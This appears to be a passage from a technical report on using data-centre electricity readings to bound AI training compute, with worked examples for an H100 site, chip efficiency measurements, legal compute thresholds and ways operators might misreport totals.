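Until someone runs a blind test with an independent meter, analysts have to rely on what an electricity reading can show by itself. A reading gives an upper bound on training compute because energy limits how many operations the site could have performed. The lower bound remains zero, since the operator may have used all that energy to answer users' requests, repeat calculations or keep idle servers switched on.

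Counting the servers helps a verifier set a lower bound on chip activity, but not on training. The 79,000 H100s in the 100 MW example would draw about 18 MW if all their servers were idle, so a verifier who knew the count could conclude from a 100 MW reading that most of the chips were busy. But those chips could have been running inference, or a program like Meta's that does extra calculations only to keep power steady.

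For the same reason, Kimpson and colleagues use the meter only for the upper end of their interval and the operator's declaration for the lower end.

Even counters inside the chips would mainly give an upper bound. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on secure hardware that would check how AI chips are used, proposes counting the FLOPs that "could have contributed" to an output. The count includes a chip's own operations and those of any other chips that supplied it with data, even if some of those operations did not affect the result.

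### The interval for the 100 MW site

The example site used 216 GWh in 90 days. We can calculate a simple ceiling by assuming a PUE of 1, no power for anything except the H100s, and chips that run at peak speed while drawing their rated 700 W. The energy would then cover 1.1×10^12 seconds of H100 time, or 1.1×10^27 FLOPs in BF16 and 2.2×10^27 in FP8. These ceilings are nominal, meaning they are based on the manufacturer's specifications, not measurements.

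The interval narrows as the verifier establishes more facts. Each row of the table includes the facts in the rows above it.

| What the verifier has established | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are H100s | 0 | 2.2×10^27 FLOPs |
| They computed only in BF16 | 0 | 1.1×10^27 |
| The site has 79,000 of them | 0 | 6.1×10^26 |
| All of them worked on one training run, at an MFU of at least 30% | 1.8×10^26 | 6.1×10^26 |

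The lower bound is zero in every row except the last, which requires evidence beyond the meter readings. The lower bound in that row also assumes a PUE of 1.2 and server power of 1.05 kW per H100. If the PUE could be as high as 1.3, the bound would drop to 1.7×10^26.

Without the chip count, the FP8 ceiling is 12 times the floor. Four assumptions account for the gap.

| Assumption | Value for the floor | Value for the ceiling | Contribution to the gap |
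|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 30% | 100% | 3.3 times |
| Number format | BF16 | FP8 | 2 times |
| Power per H100 | 1.05 kW | 0.70 kW | 1.5 times |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 times |

Utilization contributes the most of the four factors, but all of them matter less than the assumption that the whole site was used for training. Without that assumption, there is no lower bound to compare with the upper bound.

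### Why rated power doesn't give a safe ceiling

*The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves the inequality behind an energy ceiling. A chip with peak speed F needs at least C ÷ F seconds for C operations. If it draws power P during that time, it uses at least P × C ÷ F joules. Rearranging gives the most operations that an amount of energy E allows:

C ≤ E × F ÷ P

P is the power the chip draws while it works. The nominal ceiling replaces P with rated power, which is a maximum, so the proof no longer holds. A chip that runs near its peak speed while drawing less than its rated power can exceed the nominal ceiling.

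An upper bound on compute can be too low if it is calculated from a chip's peak speed and rated power. For the A100, those specifications imply 1.28 pJ per FP16 operation, but Kimpson and colleagues measured a value as low as 1.10 pJ, so the bound would be about 14% too low for that workload. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that an A100 repeating a single matrix instruction billions of times drew only 173 W and used about 0.56 pJ per operation, less than half the nominal figure. That loop does no useful work and avoids most of the data movement in a real program, but it shows that the lowest value from one set of experiments may not be the lowest possible.

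The same researchers tested an H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Their card had a power limit of 350 W and an FP16 peak of 756.5 TFLOP/s. The University of Tübingen lists the same peak for the H100's PCIe version, which fits into an ordinary server slot. The researchers ran the newest type of matrix instruction continuously on random numbers and on zeros.

| Format | Energy per operation at peak speed and rated power | Measured with random numbers | Measured with zeros |
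|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.46 pJ | 0.59 pJ | under 0.27 pJ |
| FP8 | 0.23 pJ | 0.28 pJ | under 0.14 pJ |

With random numbers, the card hit its power limit and slowed down, so it did somewhat fewer operations than the nominal ceiling allows. With zeros, it ran at about 96% of its FP16 peak on less than 200 W and did at least 1.7 times as many operations as the ceiling allows.

A training run on zeros would produce nothing useful, so a verifier who cares only about useful training could put more weight on the random-number results. Real training data probably fall between the two cases. The operator can also lower the clock speed and voltage, which reduces the energy per operation whatever the data.

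The ceiling also depends on which version of the H100 a site has. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet covers the SXM version, used in eight-GPU servers, and the NVL version, which has 84% of the SXM's peak speed but a power limit of 350 to 400 W, compared with 700 W for the SXM. If the example site had NVL cards, its nominal BF16 ceiling would be between 1.6×10^27 and 1.9×10^27 FLOPs instead of 1.1×10^27. The SXM's power limit is also configurable, so even knowing the exact version doesn't establish how much power each chip draws.

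Theoretical efficiency figures cause similar problems outside verification. Enskat and Wiesner criticize an earlier study that estimated AI's energy use from FLOPs and operations per watt, because it relied largely on theoretical efficiency instead of measured power. The error is more serious in verification because it can lead a verifier to clear a site that broke the rules.

A compute ceiling based on energy use should assume the lowest energy per operation measured on the relevant chips, with a margin for untested cases. The verifier could tighten it with the memory limit from the same proof, since a chip can't process data faster than its memory supplies it. An H100 SXM can fetch 3.35 TB per second, so it needs to do about 295 BF16 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. A job that did only 100 operations per byte would reach at most about a third of that peak. But the operator chooses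 the job, so this limit helps only if the verifier has checked what ran.

### Adding a limit from the number of chips

Counting the chips gives a separate upper bound on compute that doesn't depend on energy per operation, because a chip can't do more operations than its peak speed multiplied by the time available.

An A100 that draws an average of 300 W for a day uses 25.9 million joules. The table compares four ways to calculate the most FP16 operations it could have done with that energy.

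| Method | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Peak speed and rated power (1.28 pJ per operation) | 2.0×10^19 |
| Lowest value for a full matrix multiplication (1.10 pJ) | 2.4×10^19 |
| Lowest value for a repeated instruction (0.56 pJ) | 4.6×10^19 |
| Peak speed for the whole day | 2.7×10^19 |

The first two are unsafe if the chip can run as efficiently as the instruction loop did. The third is safe for that loop but much higher than necessary, since the chip would have to exceed its peak speed to reach it. The verifier should use 2.7×10^19, the lower of the last two values.

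At the 100 MW site, the chip limit is 6.1×10^26 operations in BF16 or 1.2×10^27 in FP8, a little over half the nominal energy ceiling. Zeros, low voltages and unusual software can't raise it. Hidden chips could, but they need electricity too, so the energy ceiling still applies. Using both limits protects the verifier against unexpectedly efficient chips and hidden ones.

The upper bound also needs a small margin because chips can exceed their published peak speeds. Pedersen and colleagues calculate peak speed by multiplying the number of processing units on a chip by the operations each does per clock cycle and by the maximum clock speed. For the H100 in BF16, that is 132 × 4,096 × 1,830 MHz, or 989 TFLOP/s, and a faster clock would raise it. In the Hopper tests, an RTX 4090 gaming card ran above its official clock speed and exceeded its published FP16 peak by 8%. The same margin would raise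 the BF16 limit for the 79,000 H100s from 6.1×10^26 to 6.6×10^26 FLOP.

### Energy readings too low to reach a threshold

An upper bound on compute, estimated from energy use, is most useful when it falls below a legal threshold. The next table gives the energy that 10^25 operations (the EU threshold) and 10^26 operations (California's) would take on different chips. If a site used less energy than the table gives for a threshold, it couldn't have reached that threshold under the assumptions in that row.

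| Basis | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM in BF16, rated power | 2.0 GWh | 20 GWh |
| H100 SXM in FP8, rated power | 0.98 GWh | 9.8 GWh |
| H800 in FP8, measured with random numbers | 0.78 GWh | 7.8 GWh |
| H100 NVL in FP8, 350 W limit | 0.58 GWh | 5.8 GWh |
| H800 in FP8, measured with zeros | under 0.37 GWh | under 3.7 GWh |
| Blackwell Ultra in FP4, rated power | 0.26 GWh | 2.6 GWh |
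| Vera Rubin site in FP4, rated power | 0.20 GWh | 2.0 GWh |

Based on the nominal FP8 figure, H100s that used less than about 10 GWh couldn't have reached California's threshold. The measurements show that this limit should be lowered to leave a margin. Halving it to 4.9 GWh covers the NVL version and the random-number test, but not the test with zeros. Dividing it by three, to 3.3 GWh, would probably cover that test too.

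Newer chips lower the value further. The Blackwell Ultra row combines the speed in NVIDIA's specification for a rack of 72 GPUs with the 1,400 W rating in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. The last row uses NVIDIA's figures for a 100 MW site with 40,000 GPUs from its next generation, Vera Rubin. The site's peak speed is 1.4×10^21 operations per second in FP4, fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in 20 hours. The 100 MW covers the whole site, so the value for the chips alone would be lower.

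These FP4 ceilings are much further above actual training compute than the BF16 ones, because even FP4 runs do part of their work in slower formats. In BF16, the same Vera Rubin site is about a ninth as fast and would need at least 17 GWh for 10^26 operations. But a verifier who can't check the number format has to allow for the fastest one, so each new, faster low-precision format raises the ceiling even if nobody trains entirely in it.

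For a site with unknown chips, halving the last row would give cautious limits of about 1 GWh for California's threshold and 0.1 GWh for the EU's. A site that averages 114 kW uses 1 GWh in a year, so a small university computer room could stay below the California limit. The EU limit corresponds to an average of only 11 kW, about the rated power of a single eight-H100 server. Few AI sites use so little electricity that a meter reading alone could rule out their reaching the EU threshold in a year. If an inspection shows that a site has only H100s, the EU limit rises to about 0.33 GWh, enough to run three or four such servers for a year.

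Each of these limits applies to one site over one period. Training compute is cumulative, so a verifier has to add up the limits for every site and period that might have contributed to the same model.

### Three uses of the same reading

Electricity readings are best suited to showing that a small site is below a compute threshold, because this requires only an upper bound. The verifier doesn't have to know what the chips were doing if even the worst case is below the threshold. Such a check could also limit intrusive inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes overseeing AI chips only when thousands of them operate for several months, partly to leave smaller activities alone. A low reading, together with a complete list of the site's power sources, would be evidence that a site is too small to need that oversight.

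Exposing an under-report requires a lower bound higher than the amount the operator declared. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data center's compute for inference and 20% for training, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. At the 100 MW site, the developer would declare about 0.5×10^26 FLOPs, below California's threshold, when the true figure was 2.4×10^26. The meter could read 216 GWh whether the declaration was true or false. Only evidence that the whole site was training at a reasonable MFU would give a lower bound of 1.8×10^26 and expose the false declaration.

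The verifier could instead use compute accounting, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes, and require the developer to prove that 80% of the site's chip time went to inference. Even with that proof, the remaining 20% would allow up to 1.2×10^26 operations in BF16, slightly above California's threshold. To rule out a violation, the verifier would also need a limit on utilization or proof that covers more of the chip time.

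The same report on secure hardware mentions that a developer could also under-report by presenting the stages of one large run as several unrelated smaller runs. A correct energy total for every stage wouldn't reveal that the stages were part of the same run.

An electricity reading can disprove a developer's claim to have done a large training run, but it can't confirm it. Suppose a developer says it did 3×10^26 FLOPs of BF16 training on H100s. At the nominal efficiency, the run would need at least 59 GWh. A reading of 216 GWh is compatible with the claim, but it is equally compatible with three months of inference. If the site had used only 15 GWh, the claim would almost certainly be false, because the chips would have needed about four times their nominal efficiency.

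Catching an exaggerated claim can matter as much as catching an understated one, since an operator can use inflated figures to hide secret work. A verifier can use an upper bound to catch the exaggeration only if the declared total is more than the site could have done. With 79,000 H100s, an operator could inflate a true 2.4×10^26 FLOPs to 5×10^26 and still stay below the chip limit, though the inflated figure would imply an MFU of over 80%, which a verifier should question.

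### Adding worst cases and combining probabilities

The ceilings above assume that every uncertain input takes its most extreme value. Several independent errors are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction, so an analyst who wants a realistic range can combine probabilities instead.

Suppose a cooperative operator confirms that the 100 MW site did one training run, but doesn't know the exact inputs. The analyst is 90% confident that each input is within a certain factor of its assumed value: 1.08 for PUE, 1.10 for server power and 1.30 for MFU. In the worst case, the factors multiply:

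1.08 × 1.10 × 1.30 = 1.54

The range around the estimate of 2.4×10^26 would then be 1.6×10^26 to 3.8×10^26 FLOPs. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low by the same factor, the analyst can combine their natural logarithms as the square root of a sum of squares:

combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.08)² + (ln 1.10)² + (ln 1.30)²)) = 1.34

This gives a 90% range of 1.8×10^26 to 3.3×10^26, assuming each logarithm is normally distributed. Most of the uncertainty comes from MFU. Removing all uncertainty about PUE and server power would only reduce the combined factor from 1.34 to 1.30, so an analyst should spend most of the effort on MFU.

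Combining probabilities makes sense when nobody chose the errors deliberately and the ranges come from similar sites. It suits research on industry trends, or a regulator's first estimate for an operator it trusts. The errors also have to be independent. Errors in server power and MFU often aren't, because chips usually draw more power when they do more work. An analyst who has measured energy per FLOP directly should use that measurement as a single input instead of treating power and utilization as separate sources of error.

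Worst cases are more appropriate when the operator may be cheating. A dishonest operator can choose the number format, clock speed and data so that all the errors point the same way, so how often those errors occur at honest sites is a poor guide to the risk. Kimpson and colleagues apply this reasoning to the power a GPU draws with no declared work running. They take the lowest and highest of 25 readings, including a brief peak after heavy work, because an operator could deliberately leave a GPU in that state. This gives an uncertainty of 41.2 W, compared with 23.9 W using the median for each state.

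The worst-case values in an upper bound must still be possible together. Kimpson and colleagues require every number in their formula to fit one scenario that a single device could run, with one declared format and one hidden format. Even so, they hid less work in their experiment than the formula allowed. The honest comparison run hit the GPU's power cap, so it averaged 1.84 pJ per operation instead of the assumed 2.19, which left less energy for hidden work. The hidden calculations also ran below peak speed and took up more of the available time.

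A verifier can combine random meter errors probabilistically because they don't depend on the operator's choices. In the same calculation, it should use worst-case values for utilization, number format and the share of the site used for training, unless it has independent evidence.
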